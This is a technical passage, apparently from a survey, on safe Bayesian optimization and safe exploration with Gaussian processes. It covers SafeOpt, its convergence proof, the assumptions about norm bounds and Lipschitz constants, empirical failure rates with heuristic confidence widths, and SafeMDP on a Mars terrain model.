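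By then SafeOpt has excluded most of the interior from further sampling. At $x=0.3$, for example, the true value is 0.2, and one measurement is enough to establish that this point can neither be the best nor certify anything beyond the edges of the safe set. Schreiter et al. (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, instead used an entropy criterion, which amounts to measuring the most uncertain point in the whole safe region. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, considered this rule for their own version of SafeOpt but rejected it as wasteful because it learns the entire function.

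### Why optimism fails to expand the safe set

A simpler method runs GP-UCB on the certified candidates and lets the safe set grow as a by-product, but it gets stuck in the example. After one reading at 0.45, the interval there runs from −0.2 to 0.4. The upper bound at the seed stays above 0.5 however often the learner measures it, so with β fixed GP-UCB never goes back to 0.45. The same happens at every other candidate between 0.4 and 0.5. It would take 12 readings at 0.45 to certify a point even 0.01 further on, and GP-UCB takes only one. It therefore settles on the seed, which has a value of 0.5, and never finds the peak of 1. If the model related neighbouring candidates, readings further in could rule out the edge, and GP-UCB would then not measure it at all.

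Thompson sampling draws a random function from the model and measures wherever that function is highest. It returns to 0.45 only about once in 30,000 rounds after the first reading, and less than once in 100 million after the second.

Both rules choose measurements by the reward that might be found there. Neither takes into account that a measurement at the edge of the safe set is valuable because it might certify more points as safe. Uncertainty sampling doesn't have this particular problem, since it ignores predicted reward.

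Sui and colleagues tested the restricted version of GP-UCB on 100 random functions, each with 100 different seeds. After 100 rounds, its regret was higher on average than SafeOpt's, because in some runs it neglected edge points just above the threshold and stayed at a local optimum. The gap was much smaller in two simulations based on real data, one recommending films from a set of 1,682 and the other choosing spinal stimulation using 351 recorded trials on rats. In both applications, the two safe methods had similar average sampled values, while ordinary GP-UCB soon violated the threshold. Both safe methods also explored a large part of the reachable set in the stimulation data. Amani and colleagues found a larger failure in simulations with separate reward and safety functions, where GP-UCB restricted to certified actions had almost linear cumulative regret.

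### What any safe learner can reach

SafeOpt can't promise to find the best candidate in $D$, so its guarantee needs a weaker benchmark. Suppose the learner can determine $f$ only to within ε. Starting from a safe set $S$, one step of expansion then gives

$$R_\varepsilon(S) = S \cup \{x' \in D : f(x) - \varepsilon - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \text{ for some } x \in S\}.$$

Repeating the step until nothing changes gives the reachable safe set $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. The benchmark is the highest value in it, $f^*_\varepsilon$.

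This set can depend sharply on ε. In the example, with ε = 0.05, it extends past the peak, so the benchmark is 1. With ε = 0.1, it ends at 0.4, and the benchmark is only 0.5. The true value between 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.1, so a measurement there with an error of 0.1 cannot certify any further points as safe.

SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe gap, however precise its estimates are. Suppose that beyond the peak the true value drops below 0 at $x=2.6$, recovers at $x=3$, and rises to 2 at $x=5$. The point $x=5$ is the best candidate on the line, but SafeOpt never reaches it. If the lower bound at one point certified another point beyond the gap, it would also certify every closer point, including the unsafe ones in the gap. This cannot happen while the confidence intervals and the Lipschitz constant are correct. With two or more dimensions there may be a safe way around an unsafe region, but SafeOpt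 still cannot reach a safe region that is completely surrounded by unsafe points. An engineer who knows a safe setting on the far side can add it to the seed.

### The guarantee and its proof

Suppose that $f$ has a bounded RKHS norm, that $L$ is correct, and that β is wide enough for all the intervals to hold in every round with probability at least $1-\delta$. Sui and colleagues proved that, with this probability, every measured point is safe, and that after $n^*$ rounds the recommended point is always within ε of $f^*_\varepsilon$. Here $n^*$ is the smallest number of rounds with

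$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}^2\,\gamma_{n^*}} \ge \frac{8}{\log(1+\lambda^{-2})}\cdot\frac{|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The number $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ counts the candidates that a learner with perfectly precise measurements could certify.

Safety follows by induction. If SafeOpt certified $x'$ from a safe candidate $x$, then

$$h \le \ell_n(x) - L\,d(x,x') \le f(x) - L\,d(x,x') \le f(x').$$

The second inequality holds because the interval at $x$ is valid, and the third because of the Lipschitz constant.

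To show that the safe set grows, the proof divides the run into stages, within which the safe set does not change. During a stage, the groups of possible maximizers and expanders can only shrink, because the intervals only get narrower. Any point SafeOpt measures late in a stage was therefore also available at every earlier round of that stage, and SafeOpt preferred a wider interval each time. This is the averaging argument from the MVR proof. If the stage began at round $n_0$, it gives

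$$w_n(x_n) \le \sqrt{\frac{8\beta_n^2\gamma_n}{\log(1+\lambda^{-2})\,(n-n_0)}}.$$

The denominator contains $n-n_0$, whereas the MVR bound has the total number of rounds. After an expansion, new candidates with wide intervals become available. SafeOpt could not have measured them before, so its earlier choices do not bound their uncertainty, and the averaging must restart.

Suppose that every expander's interval has shrunk to a width of at most ε, and that some uncertified $x'$ still belongs to $R_\varepsilon(S_n)$. Then there is a safe $x$ with $f(x)-\varepsilon-L\,d(x,x') \ge h$. The upper bound at $x$ is at least $f(x)$, so $x$ is an expander. Its lower bound is therefore at least $f(x)-\varepsilon$, which certifies $x'$. So by the time the widths reach ε, either the safe set has grown or it already contains everything reachable. Each expansion adds at least one candidate, so there are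 at most $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ expansions. One more stage narrows the intervals of the possible maximizers, which accounts for the +1.

### What safety adds to the bandit bound

For the same ε, SafeOpt's bound is larger than MVR's for two reasons. The first is the factor $|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1$. In the example about 310 candidates are reachable, so the factor is about 311, and a grid ten times finer would make it ten times larger. This factor is very pessimistic because the proof allows for expansions that add only one candidate each. In the example, the edge of the safe set moved from 0.45 to its final position near 2.54 in ten steps.

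The number of readings needed does depend somewhat on the number of steps, though. Suppose the true value is 0.1 throughout a strip of length 1. With the noise and β of the example, even the best choice of precision requires at least about 30 expansions of about 20 readings each to cross the strip, or around 600 readings in total. With a true value of 0.2, about 75 readings are enough. Halving the margin above the threshold makes each step half as long and requires four times as many readings per step, so the total is eight times higher. Without a safety constraint, the learner could measure the other end directly. A model that related neighbouring points could lower these numbers by sharing readings between them.

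The other increase comes from β. Like MVR, SafeOpt picks by width alone, but the readings determine which candidates it may pick, so its proof needs the adaptive width, with its extra $\gamma_n$, instead of the narrow one. The left side of the condition on $n^*$ then grows like $n/\gamma_n^2$. With the general rates for Matérn kernels, this ratio grows without limit only if $\nu > d/2$, the same restriction as for the older bandit bound. For rougher functions the theorem still holds because $D$ is finite, which keeps $\gamma_n$ logarithmic in $n$, but the bound on $\gamma_n$ is then proportional to the number of candidates.

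The constants in the original theorem are also very large. It sets $\beta_n^2$ to at least $300\,\gamma_n\log^3(n/\delta)$. At round 100, with $\gamma_n=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, each interval therefore extends more than 1,000 standard deviations on either side of the mean. Later analyses reduce this to about 6 standard deviations in the same case, if $B$ and the noise level are both 1.

The proof also requires certifying candidates with $L$, which users rarely know. Berkenkamp and colleagues instead certified a candidate whenever its lower confidence bound was above the threshold. Every measurement is still safe with high probability, but it is harder to prove that the algorithm explores everything reachable. Sui and colleagues proposed accepting either kind of certificate, which keeps a convergence guarantee with $|D|$ in place of $|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1$.

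### Expanding first and optimizing afterwards

In many applications safety and reward are different quantities, such as a patient's comfort and the strength of their grip. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended SafeOpt to this case by modelling the reward and each safety function separately and measuring the candidate with the widest interval for any of them. The theorem still holds, except that $\gamma$ must count the readings of all the functions. But the rule now compares widths in different units. If rewards vary ten times as much as safety values, the reward intervals will usually be wider, and the algorithm may do too little to expand the safe set. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the functions.

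Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, avoided the comparison by splitting the run in two. Their algorithm, StageOpt, first measures only the expander with the widest confidence interval until the safe set is complete, and then runs GP-UCB inside it. Optimism's failure to expand the safe set no longer matters at that point, because there is nothing left to expand. The guarantee for the first part has the same form as SafeOpt's. For the second part, they proved that at least one measured point has a value within ζ of the best in the safe set once a bound of order $\gamma_N/\sqrt{N}$, the older simple regret rate for GP-UCB, falls below ζ.

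In their simulations, the safety functions had a tenth of the reward's amplitude, and StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good points sooner. They ended the expansion phase when the safe set had not grown for 10 rounds, or after 80 rounds, rather than at the time given by the theorem. They also used a version of StageOpt to choose stimulation patterns for a patient with tetraplegia, in 564 trials over ten weeks. None of the patterns was unsafe, and after about 400 trials the results were better than those from the physicians' best choice. This shows that the method is usable in a clinic, but with one patient and no comparison algorithm, it can't show that StageOpt caused the improvement.

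### A richer seed

Amani and colleagues' SGP-UCB also has two phases but does not expand step by step. For the first $N'$ rounds, it measures points drawn uniformly at random from the seed. It then runs GP-UCB on all actions whose lower confidence bound for the safety function $g$ is at least $h$. Its benchmark, the best action with a margin of at least ε, may be separated from the seed by unsafe actions.

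This works if the seed is enough to determine the whole safety function $g$. If $g$ is a quadratic function of one variable, for example, readings at three different safe points determine the entire curve, so the learner can tell that a distant region is safe without approaching it. In general, the seed must contain as many actions with linearly independent features as the kernel of $g$ has features. A linear function in $d$ dimensions needs $d$ such actions. The squared exponential kernel has infinitely many features, so Amani and colleagues used a finite approximation, which needed a seed of order $(d+\log(N/\varepsilon))^d$ actions.

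The best action $x^*$ has a margin of at least ε, so the algorithm certifies it as soon as $2\beta\sigma(x^*) \le \varepsilon$. Let κ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average outer product of the seed's feature vectors, which is positive only if the seed covers every feature. With $d_g$ features, it is enough to take

$$N' = \max\left\{\frac{8\lambda^2\beta^2}{\kappa\,\varepsilon^2},\; \frac{8}{\kappa}\log\frac{d_g}{\delta}\right\}.$$

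For a linear constraint in two dimensions, with the two basis vectors as the seed, κ is 1/2. If β = 3, $\lambda=\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first phase lasts 144 rounds. If Δ is the largest difference between two rewards, this phase adds at most $\Delta N'$ to the cumulative regret. Regret in the remaining rounds satisfies the bound for unconstrained GP-UCB, so the safety constraint adds to the regret bound only through the first phase. β grows only logarithmically here, because Amani and colleagues assume $f$ and $g$ are random draws from the Gaussian process.

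In their experiments, which had 100 actions and 500 rounds, the ranking of the algorithms depended on the number of safe actions in the seed. SGP-UCB did badly with up to 10, and StageOpt still did well against it with 11 to 20. With 21 to 25, SGP-UCB had lower regret than both StageOpt and SafeOpt.

Amani and colleagues also tried replacing uniform sampling with uncertainty sampling in the first phase. They plotted the average regret of both versions over 20 simulated problems but gave no numbers for the difference. They thought uncertainty sampling might improve the first phase but did not see how to analyse it, and their proof relies on independent random draws. For a safety function with finitely many features, the MVR bound seems to provide an analysis. The standard deviation σ obeys the triangle inequality, so if the features of $x^*$ are a weighted sum of the seed's features, $\sigma(x^*)$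 is at most the sum of the absolute weights times the largest σ in the seed. MVR on the seed reduces that largest σ at the usual rate. It could even use the narrow width here, since every seed action is available from the start.

### Measuring what is informative

A wide interval is only an indirect sign that a measurement will be useful. Suppose two edge points both have σ = 0.3, but the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 at one and 1 at the other. Uncertainty sampling ranks them equally, although a measurement at the less noisy point gives about 27 times as much information about the value there.

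Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, measured usefulness directly. For any candidate $z$, let $\Psi(z)$ be 1 if $z$ is safe and 0 otherwise. Their rule selects the safe point where a reading is expected to reveal the most about the safety of some $z$:

$$x_{n+1} = \arg\max_{x \in S_n}\,\max_{z}\; I_n\big(\{x,y\};\Psi(z)\big).$$

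Here $I_n$ is the mutual information, the expected drop in uncertainty about $\Psi(z)$ after a reading $y$ at $x$. It is large when $x$ is closely correlated with $z$ and the safety of $z$ is still uncertain under the model. The rule needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a list of expanders, and it works on continuous domains.

Bottero and colleagues proved that if the safe set stops growing and the predictions in it stay between $-M$ and $M$, the variance in the safe set eventually falls below any given level. However, the number of rounds in their bound contains the factor $\exp\big(M^2/(\pi\ln 2\cdot\sigma^2)\big)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the target variance. For $M=1$ and a target variance of 0.01, this factor is above $10^{19}$. The corresponding bound for MVR only requires $N/\gamma_N$ to be about 43 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The bounds differ because Bottero and colleagues'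 rule selects readings for what they reveal about safety. A point with a prediction of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 is ten standard deviations above the threshold, so another reading there would reveal almost nothing about its safety, and the rule gives it low priority.

This rule explores but doesn't look for the maximum. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, therefore combined it with a second criterion, the information that a reading gives about the best value in the safe set, and measured wherever the larger of the two was highest. Both are amounts of information, so they have the same units. In one of their illustrations, using the second criterion alone leads to repeated measurements near the left edge of the safe set, where the reward looks promising, and the set never expands to the right, where the best point lies. They proved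 that the combined rule certifies the whole reachable set and learns the best value in it to any precision. Their definition of the reachable set doesn't use a Lipschitz constant. The set contains the points that every Gaussian process with valid intervals would certify once its uncertainty about the safe points is below ε.

Expanding everywhere can also waste measurements. In the example, even after SafeOpt has found the peak of 1, it continues to measure at the left edge, where the true value is about 0.05, in case a little more of that side is safe. Hübotter and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Active Learning*, criticized SafeOpt for expanding in all directions, including those already known to be suboptimal. Their rule, ITL, here targets all the points that might still be the best, whether or not they have been certified safe. It measures the safe point where an observation would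 give the most information about the function's values at the targets. ITL would return to the left edge only if something beyond it could still beat the peak. A learner would still need to expand in every direction to build a complete map of what is safe, perhaps because the task will change later.

### Recent results on the sample cost

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) gives a lower bound on the number of samples needed to learn unknown dynamics. Its proof converts any Gaussian process bandit problem into a dynamics-learning problem, so the lower bound of Scarlett and colleagues applies there too. Because the bandit problem has no safety constraint, the result leaves open whether a factor like $|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1$ is necessary.

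*Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a regret bound that depends on the seed's safety margin. The learner queries a linear reward function through a quantum computer and starts with one action known to be safe, the baseline, whose true margin above the safety limit is Γ. It repeats the baseline until the margin it has certified is at least three times its remaining uncertainty about that action. After that it plays mixtures of the baseline and more promising actions. The regret of each mixture is at most $6 + 9\Delta_0/\Gamma$ times the learner's uncertainty about it, where $\Delta_0$ is the regret of the baseline. With $\Delta_0 = 1$, the multiplier is 15 for a margin of 1 and 96 for a margin of 0.1. A barely safe seed therefore weakens the guarantee here too, although the effect grows more slowly than in the strip example.

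*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) finds that, in problems with several steps, every algorithm must do some exploration to rule out the unsafe actions at the edge of what the learner can safely reach. The amount depends on how far each such action's cost exceeds the limit and on how rarely an action leads to an unsafe state, a difficulty that bandits don't have.

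## What the safety certificate assumes

SafeOpt's safety proof fails if the true function leaves its confidence interval at a point the algorithm relies on. If a lower bound is too high, SafeOpt can certify an unsafe candidate and may base later certificates on that error. To keep the function inside the intervals, the user has to supply a suitable kernel, a valid norm bound B and a correct noise level. Certificates that extend from one point to its neighbours also need a Lipschitz constant L.

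The safe seed has to be correct too, because SafeOpt doesn't check it. If a seed point is unsafe, the first measurement may violate the constraint.

### Why no method can do without prior knowledge

Suppose a learner is about to try a point $x$ outside its seed. Let $f$ be a function that is safe everywhere, and let $f'$ be identical except at $x$, where it lies below $h$. The learner has never measured $x$, so its readings so far look the same under both functions, and it is equally likely to try $x$ in either case. A guarantee that covers both functions therefore cannot allow that trial. To allow it, the user must either know that $x$ is safe, which puts it in the seed, or assume something that excludes $f'$. A Lipschitz constant excludes $f'$ if the drop at $x$ is too steep, and a norm bound excludes it if the drop would make the norm too large.

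Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) note in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that without a seed, the agent could not certify any state at time 0, and nothing would constrain its first action.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) call safe exploration without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed". In their setting, the user supplies an approximate model of the dynamics, for example from a simulator, and B limits how far the real dynamics may deviate from it. The seed contains the policies that stay within the cost budget, with some margin, under every deviation B allows. A larger B therefore leaves fewer policies in the seed, and possibly none.

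Data collected later can't replace the assumed bound on the norm. If a smooth curve fits a finite set of readings, so does the same curve with a narrow dip added between two measured points, and the norm of the curve with the dip can be arbitrarily large. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that finite data in general give only a lower bound on the norm, whereas a safety certificate needs an upper bound.

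### How B changes the certified set

SafeOpt needs the adaptive width, and one widely used version of it is

$$\beta = B + \sqrt{2\Big(\gamma + 1 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)},$$

if the noise is no larger than the model assumes. With $\gamma = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is about 5.3, so β is 6.3 for $B=1$ and 10.3 for $B=5$.

Suppose the model predicts that a point is 0.5 above the threshold, with σ = 0.04, and that $L = 1$. For $B=1$ the lower bound is 0.25 above the threshold, which certifies everything within a distance of 0.25. For $B=5$ the certified radius falls to 0.09, and in two dimensions the certified disc has about an eighth of the area. If σ were 0.05, $B=5$ would certify nothing. Repeated readings at a point reduce σ roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so with β held at these values, $B=5$ requires about 2.7 times as many readings as $B=1$ to reach the same interval width.

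The term under the square root can be made smaller. In *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026) use a bound that replaces γ with the information in the readings actually taken and drops the extra 1. If that information is 3 instead of 10, the square root falls from 5.3 to 3.5. B doesn't shrink, however much data the learner collects. In their simulated pendulum experiments, B was 20, which they had estimated offline from noise-free samples of the model's error.

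Guessing B is difficult because a function with small values can have a large norm. The function $\sin(2\pi x)$ always lies between −1 and 1, but Wenzel and colleagues list its norm on the interval from −1 to 1 as 4.5, 21 and 65 for three Matérn kernels of increasing smoothness. A user who chose $B=1$ because the values never exceed 1 would set B too low for all three kernels.

### What happens with β = 2

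In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that all the implementations of SafeOpt and its variants they knew of set β by a rule of thumb, typically to a constant of 2, 3 or 4, instead of using a proven value. In the example above, β = 2 certifies a radius of 0.42, almost five times the radius for $B=5$.

At a single point, a Gaussian variable falls within two standard deviations of its mean about 95 percent of the time. But SafeOpt's intervals must hold at every point and in every round, even for a function unlike a typical draw from the model. For example, if σ is 1 before the first measurement, a function with norm 5 can be as low as −5 somewhere, but an interval with β = 2 excludes everything below −2.

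Fiedler and colleagues tested how often such intervals fail by generating 100 functions with norm 10 and 10,000 noisy data sets for each. With β = 2, the function fell outside the interval for at least one input in an average of 27 percent of cases. The rate varied greatly between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

An invalid interval doesn't always lead to an unsafe trial, since SafeOpt might never rely on it. The group therefore also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with norm 10. In the table, "never started" counts the runs in which exploration did not begin. Final performance is the value of the recommended point, scaled so that the threshold is 0 and the maximum is 100. The last row shows results for LoSBO, the group's alternative algorithm.

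| Setting | Never started (%) | Unsafe runs, average (%) | Unsafe runs, worst function (%) | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93 | 3.95 | 28.62 | 88.75 |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16 | 0.859 | 13.38 | 88.76 |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40 | 0 | 0 | 82.45 |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34 | 0 | 0 | 76.69 |
| LoSBO | 0.018 | 0 | 0 | 90.90 |

The worst-function column matters because a theorem for a fixed function guarantees safety for every function that meets its assumptions. A user has one function and can't tell in advance whether it is difficult. With $B=2.5$, the average failure rate is below the permitted 1 percent, but the worst function fails 13 times as often as permitted. Choosing a very high $B$ to be safe also has a drawback, since setting it to twice the correct value prevented two thirds of the runs from starting.

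These were artificial functions of one variable, and robotics groups have reported success with a constant β. But a user who finds a good constant by trial and error has already taken the risk that the certificate is meant to prevent.

A wrong kernel can also invalidate a correct B. Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt a Matérn kernel with a length scale four times too long, which overstated the similarity between distant points. They report unsafe trials in 12.57 percent of all runs and 9.43 percent of runs on the worst function. An average can't exceed the worst case, so one of these figures must be wrong, but both are roughly ten times the permitted rate. When the length scale was right, using a squared exponential kernel for functions from a Matérn kernel made almost no difference to performance.

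For some functions, no B is large enough. For example, linear functions are not in the RKHS of the squared exponential kernel, so Jagdt and colleagues added a linear kernel to theirs.

### A certificate from a Lipschitz constant

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, does not use the Gaussian process for safety. It assumes that the noise never exceeds a known size $E$ and that $L$ is correct. A reading $y$ at $x_n$ then shows that $f(x_n) \ge y - E$, so LoSBO certifies every $x$ with

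$$y - E - L\,d(x_n,x) \ge h.$$

If both constants are right, every trial is safe with certainty, whatever the kernel or β. LoSBO still measures the possible maximizer or expander with the widest Gaussian process interval, but β affects only how efficiently it searches. Fiedler and colleagues set β to 2.

The results in the table depend on a good value for $L$. Fiedler and colleagues computed the steepest slope of each true function on a fine grid and added 10 percent, which is impossible when the function is unknown. For practical use, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving $L$ from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. An engineer may well know how quickly a motor's temperature can change with its load, but is unlikely to know an RKHS norm. Estimating $L$ from trials on the real system would be circular,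 because those trials already have to be safe.

LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of exploring the reachable safe set. Its inventors suspect that it could fail to explore properly in unusual cases, though they did not see this in their experiments. They also set $E$ to twice the largest possible noise, so that a safe point would not give a reading that looked like a violation. With this setting, a point whose margin above the threshold is smaller than the largest noise can never be used to certify a neighbour, even after many measurements.

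Murali and colleagues extend the Lipschitz approach to decision problems with known transitions. They estimate safety at a state by a weighted average of readings from nearby states. The half-width of their confidence interval is $L$ times the radius of that neighbourhood, plus a noise term. More data shrinks the noise term, but the first term shrinks only if the user chooses a smaller neighbourhood. Their safety theorem requires a known $L$ but no norm bound.

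### Estimating the norm during the run

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues object that $L$ is about as hard to estimate as the norm. They keep SafeOpt's intervals and update $B$ in every round. Their algorithm draws 1,000 random RKHS functions that fit the readings up to noise. It may discard nearly 80 of the largest norms, and then sets $B$ to the largest one left. An earlier version, *PACSBO* (2024), also estimated the norm with a guarantee, but did not prove that the resulting algorithm was safe.

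At the chosen settings, there is 99 percent confidence that the estimate is at least the true norm in all rounds with probability 90 percent. If the confidence intervals also hold with probability 99 percent, the whole run is safe with probability about 89 percent. This is much weaker than the 99 percent that a user with a correct B would have.

The theorem also assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this "implies a sampling oracle" and places a prior on $f$. Instead of guessing B, the user has to choose how to generate the random functions, including the range of their coefficients. If the true function is much rougher than those functions, the estimate can still be too low.

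In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the algorithm underestimated the norm twice. This is well within the permitted rate, but the test functions were random sums of kernel functions, much like the ones the algorithm draws. In another test, where the true norm was 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials with $B=1$ and missed the optimum with $B=25$, while the new algorithm made no unsafe trials and found the optimum. It also tuned the controller of a real rotating pendulum in 30 rounds without an unsafe trial. The last two tests used a version that also estimates norms separately in small cubes around the measured points, where the function may be smoother than it is overall.

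Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm before exploration begins. They measure the function on finer and finer grids, compute the norm of the smoothest curve through each set of points, and extrapolate to a grid with no gaps. For $\sin(2\pi x)$ and the middle kernel, where the true norm is 21.19, their estimated upper bound was 21.29. The theory behind the extrapolation is exact only in the limit, so an estimate from a finite grid is partly heuristic. The method also requires noise-free readings across the whole domain, including any unsafe regions, so it could provide B from a simulator but not from a robot that has yet to explore.

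### Bounds without a norm, and other noise models

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) do not need a norm bound in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*. The user chooses a set of basis functions and a distribution for their coefficients. The algorithm draws many random functions, adjusts each one to fit the readings up to simulated noise, and uses the lowest and highest values at each point as the ends of the interval. The basis can include step functions, so the method can represent sudden jumps, which a Lipschitz constant excludes.

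In an example with 1,000 grid points, the standard theorem required 21,338 random functions. Only 41 of them reached the edges of the interval, so the rest had no effect on it. A second theorem takes into account how many functions reach the edges, and with it the algorithm needed 1,877 random functions in total.

The guarantee requires the true function to follow the same distribution as the adjusted random functions. Those functions are generally not draws from the Bayesian posterior, so this remains an assumption even if the user's prior is right. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong sampling model to future work. The guarantee also covers only one trial at a time. With the paper's settings, each trial may be unsafe with probability up to 10 percent, which gives no useful limit on the probability that at least one of 20 trials is unsafe. All 20 trials on a real pendulum were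 safe.

Two other papers concern the noise. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives a tight bound for functions with several outputs, such as the dynamics of a quadrotor. The bound holds with certainty if the noise is bounded. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) tests a new bound on a safe-control task. Its success rate was up to 1.1 percent below that of the best older bound when data was scarce, but it did better than all the others when data was plentiful.

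### One σ for exploration and safety

In safe uncertainty sampling, σ determines both which points the learner may measure and which of them it measures next. Jagdt and colleagues' controller, for example, looks for a path with a large total σ, subject to safety constraints that it calculates from the same σ.

If β is too small but σ is right, the learner still ranks the points correctly by uncertainty. But every interval is too narrow, so the learner may add unsafe points to the safe set and stop too early.

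A wrong kernel changes σ itself. In the delivery-robot example, σ for a speed of 2.0 was 0.99 after one lap at 1.0 metres per second. With a length scale four times too long, it would be only 0.54. Suppose the safety threshold is 0, the lap scored 3, and β is 2. The lower bound at 2.0 is then −1.6 with the original kernel, so the robot may not try that speed, but 1.3 with the wrong kernel, so it may try it immediately. The wrong kernel also makes the safer intermediate test at 1.5 look less useful, because it lowers σ there from 0.82 to 0.38.

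If the kernel is wrong, the predicted uncertainty σ can be wrong too. Unexpected readings don't correct it, because σ depends on where the learner measured and not on the values it read. LoSBO doesn't use σ in its safety certificate, so a wrong kernel can waste measurements but can't make a trial unsafe.

The engineers could re-estimate the kernel from new readings, but these all come from the safe region, and the function may be much rougher outside it. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its distance from a target by $a$ at every step. It slowly approaches the target if $a = 0.9999$ and moves away exponentially if $a = 1.0001$. A kernel fitted only to safe values of $a$ could therefore be too smooth at the boundary, where the certificate's accuracy matters most.

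## Finite environments with known transitions and an unknown safety function

SafeOpt can test any candidate it has certified, but a Mars rover must first drive to a location and be able to drive on afterwards. The simplest version of this problem has a finite set of states, such as the cells of a map. The agent knows where every action leads, but it doesn't know the safety function $g(s)$, which must be at least $h$ in every state it enters.

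### Reachability and returnability

Write $s \to s'$ if some action takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$. Turchetta and colleagues add two conditions to the safety certificate. Reachability means that the agent can enter the state in one step from its current safe set $S$:

$$\mathrm{Reach}(S) = S \cup \{s : s' \to s \text{ for some } s' \in S\}.$$

Returnability means that it can get back to $S$ while passing only through the set $C$ of states certified to be above the threshold. For a single step this gives

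$$\mathrm{Ret}(C,S) = S \cup \{s \in C : s \to s' \text{ for some } s' \in S\}.$$

Adding states in this way until nothing changes gives $\overline{\mathrm{Ret}}(C,S)$, the states with a return route of any length. The new safe set contains the states that pass all three tests:

$$S_n = C_n \cap \mathrm{Reach}(S_{n-1}) \cap \overline{\mathrm{Ret}}(C_n, S_{n-1}).$$

An example is a warehouse floor with two rows of four cells, A B C D above E F G H. The robot can drive both ways between A and B, B and C, A and E, E and F, G and H, and D and H. It can also drive down ramps from B to F, C to G and D to C, but they are too steep to climb. There are no other connections. Only H, a forklift lane, is unsafe. The seed is {A, B}, and the robot's readings have already certified every cell except H.

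From the seed, the robot can reach C, E and F in one step. C and E lead straight back to the seed, and F leads back through E, so all three join the safe set. In the next round the robot could roll from C into G, but the only exit from G leads to H, so G fails the return test. The robot could return from D through C, but it could enter D only from H, so D fails the reachability test. The safe set stops growing at five cells, although a bandit learner could measure all seven cells that are above the threshold.

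### Driving to the most uncertain expander

Turchetta and colleagues' SafeMDP algorithm builds on these tests and follows SafeOpt closely. In each round it updates the safe set, picks the expander with the widest confidence interval, travels there by the shortest safe route and takes a reading. It stops when no expander's interval is wider than ε. The seed must contain a route between any two of its states, but a single state where the robot can stay put is enough. Because every state in the safe set also has a certified route from the seed and another back, a safe route to the next target always exists.

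Under the same assumptions as SafeOpt's, Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every state the agent enters is safe. With the same probability, after at most $n^*$ measurements the safe set contains all of $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$ and nothing outside $\bar R_0(S_0)$, where $n^*$ is the smallest number with

$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}^2\,\gamma_{n^*}} \ge \frac{8}{\log(1+\lambda^{-2})}\cdot\frac{|\bar R_0(S_0)|}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

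In SafeMDP, each expansion step in the definition of the reachable safe set must also satisfy reachability and returnability. Apart from that, the condition is SafeOpt's without the +1, because SafeMDP doesn't look for a maximum.

The SafeMDP proof reuses SafeOpt's induction that carries safety from one certified state to the next. It also reuses the bound on the widest expander's interval while the safe set stays fixed, which Turchetta and colleagues took directly from Sui and colleagues. The new part shows that the safe set grows. In a bandit, certifying one new candidate is enough, but in SafeMDP the agent must also certify the whole return route, as F needs E in the warehouse. The proof uses the fact that once every expander's interval is at most ε wide, the agent has certified everything that measurements of precision ε in the current safe set could certify. The return routes in the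 definition of $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$ run only through such states.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120 by 70 metre terrain model of Mars, divided into one-metre cells. The area has a hill too steep for the rover to climb and a crater that it could enter but not leave. Safety there depends on the direction of travel, so they treated each move as an extra state between two cells. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored more than 80 percent of the safely reachable area. When they removed the return test, the rover soon reached a place with no safe route to its next target. It crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move when they instead removed the safety threshold.

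Another variant kept both tests but measured the most uncertain safe move, whether or not it could expand the safe set. It was safe but explored only a small part of the area in the same number of rounds. Berkenkamp and colleagues had rejected this rule for bandits because they expected it to be inefficient, and the terrain experiment supports that expectation. The theorem doesn't cover any of these runs, because Turchetta and colleagues used a small constant instead of the proven confidence width.

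### The cost of travel

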